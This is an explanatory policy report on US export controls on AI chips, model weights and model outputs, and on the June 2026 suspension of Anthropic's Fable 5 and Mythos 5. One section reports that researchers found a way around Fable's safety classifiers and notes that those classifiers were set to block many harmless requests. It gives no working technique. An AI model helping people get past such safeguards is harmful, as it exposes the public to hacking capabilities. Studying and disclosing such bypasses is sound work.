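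The episode also weakens the argument that the United States should sell China chips to keep it dependent on them. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours strict controls, argued that China would restrict American chips to create demand for its own whatever Washington did. China has since done so with the H20 and the H200. Chan may still be right that the controls of 2022 and 2023 sped up China's drive for its own chips, which dates back at least to a 2014 plan. Those rules made the danger of depending on Nvidia obvious, and Beijing remained wary after Washington lifted them.

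### Were the controls ever really tried?

Supporters of the controls reply to Graylin and Rosenwasser that China still had good chips during those three years, because its companies could lawfully buy the H800 and then the H20, and could smuggle or rent better ones. Huawei stockpiled foreign processors and memory before the rules covered them. Developers may also use a chip for years after buying it, so a control may not hurt them until several years after it is imposed.

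The effects should also grow if leading models keep requiring more compute. A stockpile that was ample for training V3 would be far too small for a frontier model today.

These points are true, and they make the narrowing gap much weaker evidence against controls than it first appears. But if every Chinese success is attributed to loopholes, no result could count against the policy. Any real policy also has loopholes, so the fair comparison is with controls that a small agency can enforce. The American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* notes that Western controls during the Cold War delayed the Soviet bloc's acquisition of technology but didn't prevent it, and recommends judging chip controls by the same modest standard.

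### How many months have the controls gained?

No published study seems to measure how long the controls have delayed Chinese models. The nearest estimates concern hardware. Del Sozzo (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, examines the differences in performance that could result from denying China the controlled chips. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that importing three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI compute than its own factories could produce in any year before 2028 or 2029. TrendForce, a market research firm, summarized this as a boost of at least two to three years in computing capacity.

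The comparison is plausible. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, so three million of them would be more than three times Huawei's estimated output for 2026. But a two-year delay in computing capacity does not delay models by two years, because algorithms keep improving.

The arithmetic that converts stolen algorithms into months of lead gives a rough answer here too. If the controls divide a developer's compute by $k$, while growth in compute and better algorithms together multiply effective compute at the frontier about sevenfold a year, the delay in months is:

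$$12 \times \frac{\ln k}{\ln 7}$$

| Compute left to the developer | Delay |
|---|---|
| Half | 4 months |
| A quarter | 9 months |
| A tenth | 14 months |

Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips provide almost half of China's AI compute. If so, perfect enforcement might delay Chinese developers by about four more months, if they all lost the same share of their compute. This calculation ignores any extra effort that scarcity brings out in engineers, which would shorten the delay, and the experiments they could no longer run, which would lengthen it. The controls so far have probably gained the United States months rather than years, but the estimate is too crude to determine how many.

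### What would change each side's mind?

The new rule on rented chips offers a better test of chip controls than anything in the past four years. Z.ai and Moonshot both face tougher defences against distillation, but Moonshot depends more on chips abroad. If Moonshot loses much more ground than Z.ai during 2027, the loss of chips is the likely cause. If both lose the same amount, the tougher defences against distillation are the better explanation. Two companies are a very small sample, and Moonshot has turned to distilling Google's and Meta's models, which complicates the comparison, so researchers would want to see the same pattern in other Chinese laboratories.

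Supporters of the controls should reconsider if Kimi K4 arrives early in 2027 and private tests show it as close to the frontier as its predecessors, provided that BIS is enforcing the rule and no large flow of smuggled chips explains the result. They should also reconsider if a Chinese company trains a leading model entirely on Chinese chips at a competitive cost. Meituan says it has already trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is plausible. But a model of that size is not necessarily a leading one, and DeepSeek had to go back to Nvidia for V4.

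Critics such as Graylin and Rosenwasser should accept that denial can preserve a lead if the gap on private tests widens through 2027 and 2028, especially at the laboratories with the fewest chips. Their claim that the controls backfire will take longer to test, because they predict that Chinese chipmaking will grow fast enough to make up for the compute China lost. That prediction will have failed if Huawei is still producing only a few percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2030, long after its foreign memory has run out. If Huawei is producing a quarter as much by then, the controls will have given the United States a few years' advantage but also helped create a serious competitor.

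## Can export law cover model weights, software and knowledge?

American export law has covered information as well as goods for decades. It works tolerably well for secret files that only a few companies hold, such as the weights of closed models. It does not apply to weights that their owner has published, and nobody has worked out how to apply it to a chatbot's answers.

### What the law treats as an export

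The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS authority over commodities, software and technology. The act defines technology as "information, in tangible or intangible form, necessary for the development, production or use" of another item, as the law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Both a blueprint for a radar and an engineer's spoken explanation of it count as technology.

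Under the EAR, a company "releases" technology or source code when it lets a foreign person inspect an item closely enough to learn what is in it, or shares the contents with them in speech or writing. The EAR treat a release in another country as an ordinary export, and a release inside the United States as a "deemed export" to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. US green card holders and people granted US asylum do not count as foreign persons.

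The EAR exclude published information, which the public can get and pass on without restriction. A similar exclusion covers research that its authors are free to publish and intend to publish. Neither exclusion covers methods that an AI developer keeps secret.

Anything that BIS regulates but has not put on its list of controlled items is classed as EAR99. A company can send EAR99 items to most of the world without a licence, but needs one for embargoed countries, organisations on the Entity List or buyers who plan a forbidden use.

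### Sending weights, posting weights and reading code

An American developer that sends the weights of its best closed model to a partner in Canada over the internet has exported them. But if it encrypts the file end to end and keeps the key, the EAR generally do not count the transfer as an export until the partner gets the key. BIS deleted its only classification for model weights in November 2026, so the file probably falls into EAR99 and needs no licence. BIS can still require a licence by letter, as the Commerce Department did with two Anthropic models in June 2026.

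If the developer instead posts the weights for anyone to download, they are published and the EAR no longer apply. This looks backwards, because the developer needs a licence to give the file to one Chinese company on the Entity List but not to give it to the whole world, including that company. The usual defence is that a government can't usefully restrict what anyone can download, and that requiring a licence to publish would threaten free speech. It is less clear what counts as published. Some open-weight models come with terms that limit who may use them or pass them on, so a strict official could argue that the weights are not really published. It is also unclear whether weights count as published when someone leaks them against the owner's wishes, as happened with Meta's LLaMA.

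The third case is a foreign engineer who reads her employer's training code in California. This release of source code is a deemed export to her home country. The control list has no entry specifically for the training code of general-purpose AI models, so the employer usually needs no licence. It might need one if she worked on a listed technology, such as some chip designs. If she read controlled technology remotely from London, that could be an ordinary export, as the law firm Freshfields notes in *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026).

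BIS could add training methods to the control list. A developer with many foreign researchers might then need licences before they could attend its meetings, because describing a controlled method in conversation also counts as releasing it. In principle, the deemed export rule therefore covers even tacit knowledge if someone explains it to a foreign colleague, though BIS would find that very hard to enforce.

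### The first control on weights

Weights fit awkwardly into these categories because a lawyer could call them either part of the software or information for using it. Mayer Brown notes that the EAR's definition of technology includes the word "models", but that the word has been there since at least 1996.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) settled the question for a time in January 2025 by listing model weights as technology. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created classification 4E091, which covered the weights of closed models trained with $10^{26}$ or more operations. The count included later training, such as fine-tuning, but not data collection and preparation.

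The rule required a licence to send such weights anywhere in the world. Companies with headquarters in the United States or 18 allied countries could receive them without one if they met security conditions, but BIS would refuse most applications for other recipients. The rule also covered weights trained abroad on chips subject to the EAR, in effect treating the weights as a product of the data centre. The licence requirement did not apply to deemed exports to staff of American and allied companies, so a Chinese engineer at an American laboratory could have kept working on its models.

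BIS exempted open-weight models because it judged that their benefits outweighed their risks "for now". It knew of no open-weight model that had passed the threshold. Companies could also train an open-weight model further, using up to $2\times10^{25}$ operations and sometimes more, without making it subject to export controls.

### How large is a run of 10^26 operations?

Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If a training run gets 40 percent of that in practice, or about $4\times10^{14}$, the threshold amounts to:

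$$\frac{10^{26}}{4\times10^{14}} = 2.5\times10^{11}\text{ chip-seconds} \approx 69\text{ million chip-hours}$$

That would occupy about 32,000 H100s for three months and cost roughly $140 million at $2 per chip-hour. It would use 25 times the chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for its V3 model.

This is not a large training run by the standards of 2026. On the capacity estimates given earlier, Huawei's data centre at Horinger could finish it in about five weeks, and SpaceX's Colossus 2 could finish it in two and a half days if all its chips worked on it. American developers seldom publish their training compute, but Epoch AI has estimated that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about $5\times10^{26}$ operations. The leading closed models of 2026 have very probably passed the threshold too.

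It is less certain that the best Chinese models have passed it. A common rule of thumb for the number of operations, $C$, is:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights that work on each token and $D$ is the number of training tokens. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights in total, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. If a tenth of them worked on each token, training K3 would take $10^{26}$ operations at about 60 trillion tokens, four times as many tokens as DeepSeek used for V3. K3 could therefore be a strong model and still fall below the $10^{26}$ threshold.

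BIS chose training compute as a "reasonable proxy" for performance and acknowledged that better measures might appear. Training compute can understate a model's performance because better algorithms get more out of each operation, and because a distilled model benefits from operations that another company paid for.

The rule's second test, which would have mattered more by now, exempted any closed model less capable than the best model with published weights, on the reasoning that nobody would bother to steal it. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, some leading closed models already ranked below it in one firm's tests. If BIS had been enforcing 4E091, those models could have become exempt, however much compute had been used to train them.

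BIS never enforced 4E091, its control on model weights. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told enforcement officials in May 2025 not to enforce any of the AI Diffusion Framework, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025). The November 2026 rule on rented chips then removed 4E091 from the regulations, Morrison Foerster reports. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could list models again under 0Y521, a holding category for new technologies. BIS used that category for AI in January 2020, when it controlled software for training neural networks to recognise objects in satellite images.

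### A prompt from Paris

When a user in Paris types a question into an American chatbot, the text goes to a server, for example in Virginia, and the server sends text back. The weights stay in Virginia. If the developer copies the weights to a server near Paris to speed up replies, it exports them, even though the service is otherwise the same for the user.

Three BIS advisory opinions bear on the first arrangement. Those of 2009 and 2014 left rented computing power outside the EAR, and one from 2011 excused cloud providers from seeking deemed export licences for foreign technicians who might see customers' data. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS's position was that a company could let foreigners use software on an American server without exporting anything, as long as they could not download the software and did not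 receive code, a licence key or controlled technology.

The 2025 framework kept this position and put no new restrictions on access through apps and programming interfaces. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic instead treated access to a model as a release, an approach Mayer Brown calls novel.

Opponents of the new reading can point to the Remote Access Security Act, which would add "remote access" to the activities that the 2018 act lets BIS control. They can argue that Congress would not need to grant this power if BIS already had it. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Its sponsor, Mike Lawler, told the House that "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items" (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The Senate sponsors said in a press release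 that the 2018 act "does not explicitly address remote access" (Senator Dave McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025).

This point is fair but not decisive. Legislators often pass bills to remove doubt, and IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* describes this bill as clarifying BIS's authority. Courts also give little weight to bills that have not become law, and the views of one chamber in 2026 are poor evidence of what Congress meant in 2018. The advisory opinions seem to merit more weight, because BIS had published all three before Congress wrote the 2018 act and Congress did not overrule them. BIS may change its position, but since 2024 courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

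If the bill passes, BIS will have a much stronger legal basis. The House text covers access by any "foreign person" to any item under US jurisdiction, if the Commerce Secretary determines that its use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The definition is not limited to particular countries, so BIS could apply it to the user in Paris, although Representative Michael Baumgartner told the House that the bill concerned people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China. The Senate version depends on a definition of cloud infrastructure services that IAPS considers too narrow. If that definition covers only rented computers, it might leave out chatbots. Freshfields reported at the end of July that the Senate had not yet voted.

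In November, BIS got around this problem for rented chips by attaching a condition to the chips' sale. That method works only when somebody ships something abroad, so BIS can't use it when foreign users access a model that runs on servers in Virginia.

### When the answer itself is controlled

A model's answer might be an export even if using the model is not. The EAR and the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules for weapons, both control technical information according to its content, whether an engineer or a model wrote it.

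The Law Reform Institute tested whether AI models produce export-controlled information, working with an expert who used to classify such information for the State Department. The team asked models from four leading American developers about several kinds of weapon in plain questions, without tricks. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category, according to Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*. Nobody built anything from the answers, so the test does not show that they were correct. A developer could reasonably argue that a wrong design is not information "necessary" for making a weapon.

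Just Security considers the developer of a closed model to be the exporter, because the developer decides who gets access and what safeguards to install. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so a developer could be liable even if a user tricked the model. A developer has a weaker case than a cloud provider for denying responsibility for what customers do, because the developer's model supplies the information and a cloud provider only rents out computers.

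The exclusion for published information covers many of a model's answers, since models learn largely from public text. It may not cover an answer that combines scattered facts into a working procedure nobody has published, and sending that answer to one user does not count as publishing it.

A developer has no practical way to comply fully with export law. An expert may need hours to classify one piece of information, and the result also depends on the user's nationality and location, which the user can fake. Refusing every question that touches on a controlled subject would make the model useless for much of engineering. Just Security recommends that the government concentrate on the most dangerous subjects and consider what foreign models can already provide. That seems the only workable approach, because if every developer breaks a rule daily, officials can use it to punish whichever one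 they choose.

Developers can do more about their own staff. A foreign employee who uses an internal model without safeguards might receive controlled information, which would be a deemed export. Universities and defence contractors already handle this risk with access logs, staff screening and training.

### The fight over encryption

The United States has tried to control easily copied software before. Until 1996 it classed most encryption software as a weapon, and it generally let companies export only products with short keys, typically 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough that in 1995 a French student using idle computers broke a message protected by Netscape's export version in eight days.

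People found ways around the controls. Phil Zimmermann released the encryption program PGP in 1991, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years, then dropped the case. In 1995 MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book, which anyone could legally export, scan and turn back into software.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle, with its source code and a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and in 1995 he sued. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a federal judge held that source code is speech. A panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed by two votes to one in May 1999. It reasoned that programmers use source code to exchange ideas, and that the rules gave officials too much discretion to block publication, with too little review by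 courts.

The decision is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. The panel did not hold that all software is speech, and it left open the status of object code, the form that machines run. The court then withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before the rehearing, and the case ended without a final ruling on the question. Later that year, another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code.

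While the controls lasted, large software companies obeyed them, and many foreign customers got weak encryption for most of the 1990s. Export law could restrain companies with products to sell, but it could do little to stop private individuals from spreading a file.

The owners of frontier weights mostly want to keep them secret, which favours control. Cryptographers publish their methods so that others can look for flaws, and a good method stays secure even when everyone knows it. Closed weights, however, lose most of their commercial value once they are public, so Anthropic and OpenAI have little reason to bring a case like Bernstein's.

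Large models also need much more hardware than PGP, which ran on an ordinary home computer. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.4 terabytes when stored at four bits each, and just holding them in memory would take 18 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. A government that controls chips can therefore limit what a rival does with a copied model, at least on a large scale. This control is less effective for smaller models, many of which run on a single chip or a laptop.

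The free-speech argument is also weaker for weights than for source code, because people don't generally write or read weights to communicate ideas, although researchers do study them. A developer who wanted to publish weights could still argue that a ban restricted its speech. A researcher with a paper on a new training method would be in almost the same position as Bernstein, and a rule requiring her to get a licence before publishing would probably fail in court.

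Controls on model weights most resemble the earlier controls on encryption where foreigners can supply the same thing. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, so American controls were mainly holding back American sellers. Controls on American weights could have the same effect because of open-weight models from China, but only for abilities that those models already have.

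## What happened when the United States restricted foreign access to two AI models in June 2026?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without a licence. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Ten days earlier, President Trump had set up a review of new models that was voluntary for developers.

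### From a voluntary review to a licence

The White House called off a signing ceremony for the executive order on government review of AI models on 21 May because of worries that it would hold American companies back, and the final version cut the review period from 90 days to 30, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. Agencies had until 1 August to work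 out the details. This part of the order does not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing a model, but another clause left the agencies' existing legal powers intact, including export controls.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, when the agencies had barely started. The two share one underlying model. Mythos 5 went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work. Fable 5 went to the public with much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that might help a hacker. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 therefore relied on its safeguards to keep this ability from the public.

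Accounts differ on whether the government agreed to the release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had helped test Fable 5 and approved it (Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). But an official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause (Transformer, *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*). Different offices may have given different answers, or the official may have been referring to the days after the launch.

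The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It was an "is-informed" letter, the tool the government had used a year earlier to stop sales of Nvidia's H20 chip. Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for an individual licence before any export, re-export or transfer of either model, including deemed exports, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in News Times. He threatened the company with "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if it did not comply.

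The order also covered foreigners living in the United States, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. A Canadian student in Chicago could no longer use Fable, and neither could Anthropic's foreign engineers. Anthropic said that evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that it would obey the order but disagreed with it. It said Lutnick had given no details of the security concern, and it objected to recalling a product used by "hundreds of millions of people" over one narrow fault. Its older models stayed available.

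### How access came back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, this time to Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown. Lutnick had decided that the safeguards were good enough for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The organisations on an attached list no longer needed a licence, and neither did their foreign employees or Anthropic's. Lutnick also cited Anthropic's promise to work with the government on standards and releases, without explaining what it involved, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

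The model with fewer safeguards returned first because officials could check a short list of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, but could not check the public.

On 30 June Lutnick's department lifted the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and report them, to disclose malicious use of either model, and to work with the government on how it releases current and future models. The department kept the right to reimpose the licensing requirement if Anthropic broke these promises or if circumstances changed, according to Cybersecurity News (2026).

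| Period | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | Anthropic's customers generally | A few vetted partners |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | Approved American organisations |
| From 1 July | Anthropic's customers generally | Vetted partners, with the government involved in adding more |

### What was wrong with Fable's safeguards?

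The order came after researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found and reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon told the government, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, was in touch with the administration about it, a person close to the White House told Semafor.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, gave the administration's version on X the next day. He wrote that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused because he did not consider the risk serious. Sacks compared the capabilities unlocked by the bypass to a working cyber weapon and accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety.

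Anthropic answered that the bypass had revealed only a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could find. Its fuller account on 30 June added that, in one case, Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic had by then tried the same task on other models, and all of them produced the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7.

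Many security professionals agreed with Anthropic. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the order, and more than 80 people signed it within days. They argued that models like Mythos were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, according to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. But Stamos said in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that only Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, could turn such demonstrations into attacks that run entirely by themselves.

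Stamos's distinction is more useful than the letter's slogan because he concedes that Mythos can do something other models can't. The public evidence suggests the bypass did not give Fable's users that ability, which is the point that matters. Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which badly wanted its product back, but anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison with other models.

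Officials could still reasonably fear that a minor bypass meant there were more serious ones. Anthropic says that no developer can make a model's safeguards perfect, and that someone will probably find a bypass that defeats most of them. In its defence, it says it set Fable's classifiers to block many harmless requests, so that a minor bypass would mostly let harmless requests through. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that stops the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks more ordinary programming work than before.

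### A Chinese connection, and an old quarrel

In his letter, Lutnick gave a different reason for the order, citing a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that the White House had acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had already got into Mythos.

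His report relies on one unnamed person. It does not identify the group or explain how the group got access or how the White House found out. Anthropic said that officials had not mentioned Chinese access in their talks about the bypass and the controls. If the report is true, it helps explain why Lutnick restricted Mythos 5 as well as Fable 5. But the natural response to a breach of a closely held model is to find out which partner's access the intruders used, and withdrawing Fable 5 from the public does little to help with that.

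Critics suspected a political motive. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. A federal judge ruled for Anthropic in that separate dispute in August, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

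Sacks denied any connection between the two. But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order, and Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. Treating those models differently is hard to defend if several of them could do what Fable did. It would be easier to defend if officials had evidence that Fable's safeguards could fail more badly, but they have not published any.

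### Two legal grounds

Lutnick's first legal basis was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had consulted other agencies and notified the public, which they said a neighbouring provision of the act requires (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)).

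His second ground was section 744.22(b) of the EAR. It allows BIS to tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown considers the fear well founded, given how good the models reportedly are at hacking. But Lutnick applied a rule about a few countries' intelligence services to every foreigner, and the firm knows of no precedent for that. A Chinese intelligence officer can sign up from anywhere under a false name, but if that justified a worldwide licence requirement here, it would also justify one for almost any online service with a military use.

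Both grounds also require an export, and it is doubtful that answering a user's question counts as one. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines this issue for users inside the United States. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. A Fable user never sees the model's weights or code.

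The government's likely reply, according to the essay, is that distillation makes access equivalent to a release. The essay counters that the deemed export rule excludes object code, the form of software that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, it argues, the possibility of distillation should not make a chatbot's answers a release. The comparison works well as a reading of the rule but is less reassuring as policy, because distillation has become routine.

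Rozenshtein is more generous to the government, calling its authority "plausible". He separates three things a control might cover: the weights, dangerous answers, and any use of the model. The weights fit the law best, but controlling them would mostly affect Anthropic's foreign staff, possibly including the people best able to repair the safeguards. Some dangerous answers might also count as controlled technology. A ban on all foreign use goes much further, and Rozenshtein thinks the government would have to justify it by showing that Anthropic's filters did not work, which was the point in dispute.

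### Kessler's defence and Legion's lawsuit

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the order before the House Committee on Foreign Affairs in July. Representative Pramila Jayapal asked him about a report that Jassy had complained to the White House. Kessler would not confirm the report. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He added that CAISI, another part of the Commerce Department, was responsible for such assessments.

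CAISI's reported view makes his position harder to defend. Anthropic reports that CAISI researchers tested Fable's safeguards before and after the repair and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's summary of their opinion, which they may have formed after the order went out. Still, if CAISI gave Lutnick a more worrying assessment before 12 June, the government has not released it.

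Kessler also confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy Departments had not reviewed the order. He said an is-informed letter, unlike an ordinary licence decision, does not need their formal approval. Skipping that step saves time in an emergency, but it also means that nobody outside one department has to check the reasoning. The committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, complained that the administration increasingly made policy through private letters to single companies. Answering another member, Kessler said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

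One customer, the American litigation software company Legion LegalTech, sued the government in Washington on 23 June and asked the judge to cancel the order, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion had been building Fable 5 into its product. It argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act and that no existing control classification covered a model running in the cloud. It also argued that Fable's answers were "informational materials", which Congress has protected from the president's emergency economic powers.

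Legion had to show that the government had caused its loss, even though Lutnick had restricted only foreigners' access and Anthropic had switched the model off for everyone. Legion argued in its complaint that Anthropic "took no independent action", according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. Legion also had developers in Canada, who would have lost access even if Anthropic had been able to keep the model on for American users.

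The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and no ruling in the case appears to have been reported. Courts usually dismiss a lawsuit once the order it challenges has been withdrawn, but they can continue if the government could easily repeat what it did. The department kept that option open, which would help Legion. Without a ruling, the next developer to receive such a letter will know little more than Anthropic did about whether the letter is lawful.

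### Did the danger justify acting so fast?

In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless, an export lawyer, sets out the government's case. An AI model with both civilian and military uses is the kind of technology export controls are meant to cover. A public rule takes months to write, and if the bypass really had given strangers Mythos's hacking ability, attackers could have done lasting damage in the meantime.

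This is a good argument for a short pause. Anthropic partly agrees, since it wants the government to have the power to block unsafe releases under a clear law. But testers could have quickly compared Fable's results with those of other models, so the argument grew weaker each day, and the controls lasted 18 days. The controls also cut off defenders who were using Mythos 5 to find flaws. The think tank CEPA concluded that an order meant to prevent cyberattacks had hurt the people who defend against them.

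Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the lack of options between inaction and a shutdown. He argues that the United States has no trusted way to assess such a risk and no proportionate remedies for it. For instance, an order to block all security-related requests until Anthropic had repaired the classifier would have addressed most of the danger that Sacks described without restricting Fable's other uses.

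### Macron's warning and the rivals' offers

G7 leaders met in Évian, France, a few days after the shutdown. President Emmanuel Macron said it was a "good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, but called their response "strictly nationalist". He warned that American AI companies could lose value if their government switched off access like a light, and promised more money for French AI, according to Newsday (2026). He also discussed letting "trusted partners" abroad use the most advanced models, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026). Nine days later Lutnick also used the phrase "trusted partners" for his list, but the organisations that regained Mythos 5 at that point were American.

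Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy in their contracts. They advise smaller countries to negotiate guarantees of access and to keep open-weight models in reserve, since nobody can withdraw a model that runs on a country's own computers.

The Japanese developer Sakana quickly took the opportunity to promote its competing Fugu Ultra model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", and even Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised its customers to rely on open-weight models, as Lawfare reported. Moonshot AI launched its open-weight Kimi K3 two weeks after Fable returned. Choosing Kimi K3 also carried political risk, because the White House accused Moonshot of copying Fable.

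### How voluntary is the review now?

OpenAI had a much smoother experience in the same month, with a slower launch but no recall. It showed GPT-5.6 to the government before launch and, at the government's request, released it on 26 June only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI called this a "short-term step" while it and the administration worked out a repeatable process under Trump's order. The release closely resembled the arrangement in the order, although the agencies still had five weeks to finish designing that arrangement.

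Anthropic has promised to work in a similar way. It will give officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas important to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release. It will also tell officials quickly about serious bypasses and set aside staff and computing power for joint research.

Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for judging how serious a bypass is. The draft has four criteria: how much the bypass adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily other people could find it. Anthropic says the bypass Amazon reported would score low on the first, because weaker models gave the same results. A scale like this might have shortened the argument in June. The scores would be more convincing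 if government testers assigned them, since a developer has an interest in a low score for its own model.

At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the process in Trump's order. A developer may still legally decline the review, but then risks receiving a letter like Lutnick's. Kessler said he expected the government to write more rules on releases. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set the standards and procedure in law, and Anthropic has asked for rules that apply equally to every frontier developer.

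## What do controls and secrecy cost the country that imposes them?

The June shutdown cost Anthropic 18 days of sales of its best public model, a loss it could measure. Many other losses from controls and secrecy are harder to measure because they are things that didn't happen, such as a job that a foreign engineer turned down or a paper that nobody published.

### What Nvidia lost in China

In one quarter of early 2025, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20 chips before the US government required a licence to sell them to China. Nvidia (2025) reported that it could not ship another $2.5 billion worth that quarter and took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it no longer needed. It expected to lose a further $8 billion in H20 sales the next quarter, according to Fortune (2025). The lost sales total $10.5 billion, excluding the charge because it covers some of the same chips.

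Nvidia took in $46.7 billion in that next quarter, so the missing sales would have raised its revenue by about 17 percent. Sales elsewhere have since grown so fast that China matters much less to Nvidia's revenue. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's generation, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). That was 2 percent of Nvidia's reported revenue of $115.8 billion. The company had forecast $108 billion, give or take 2 percent, assuming no sales of AI computing products to China's data centres. It would have beaten the top of that range by about $3 billion even without those sales to China.

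Nvidia has stopped these shipments, and its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not explain why. Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but Beijing was withholding permission for large imports, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. Beijing's restrictions therefore account for at least some of the lost business.

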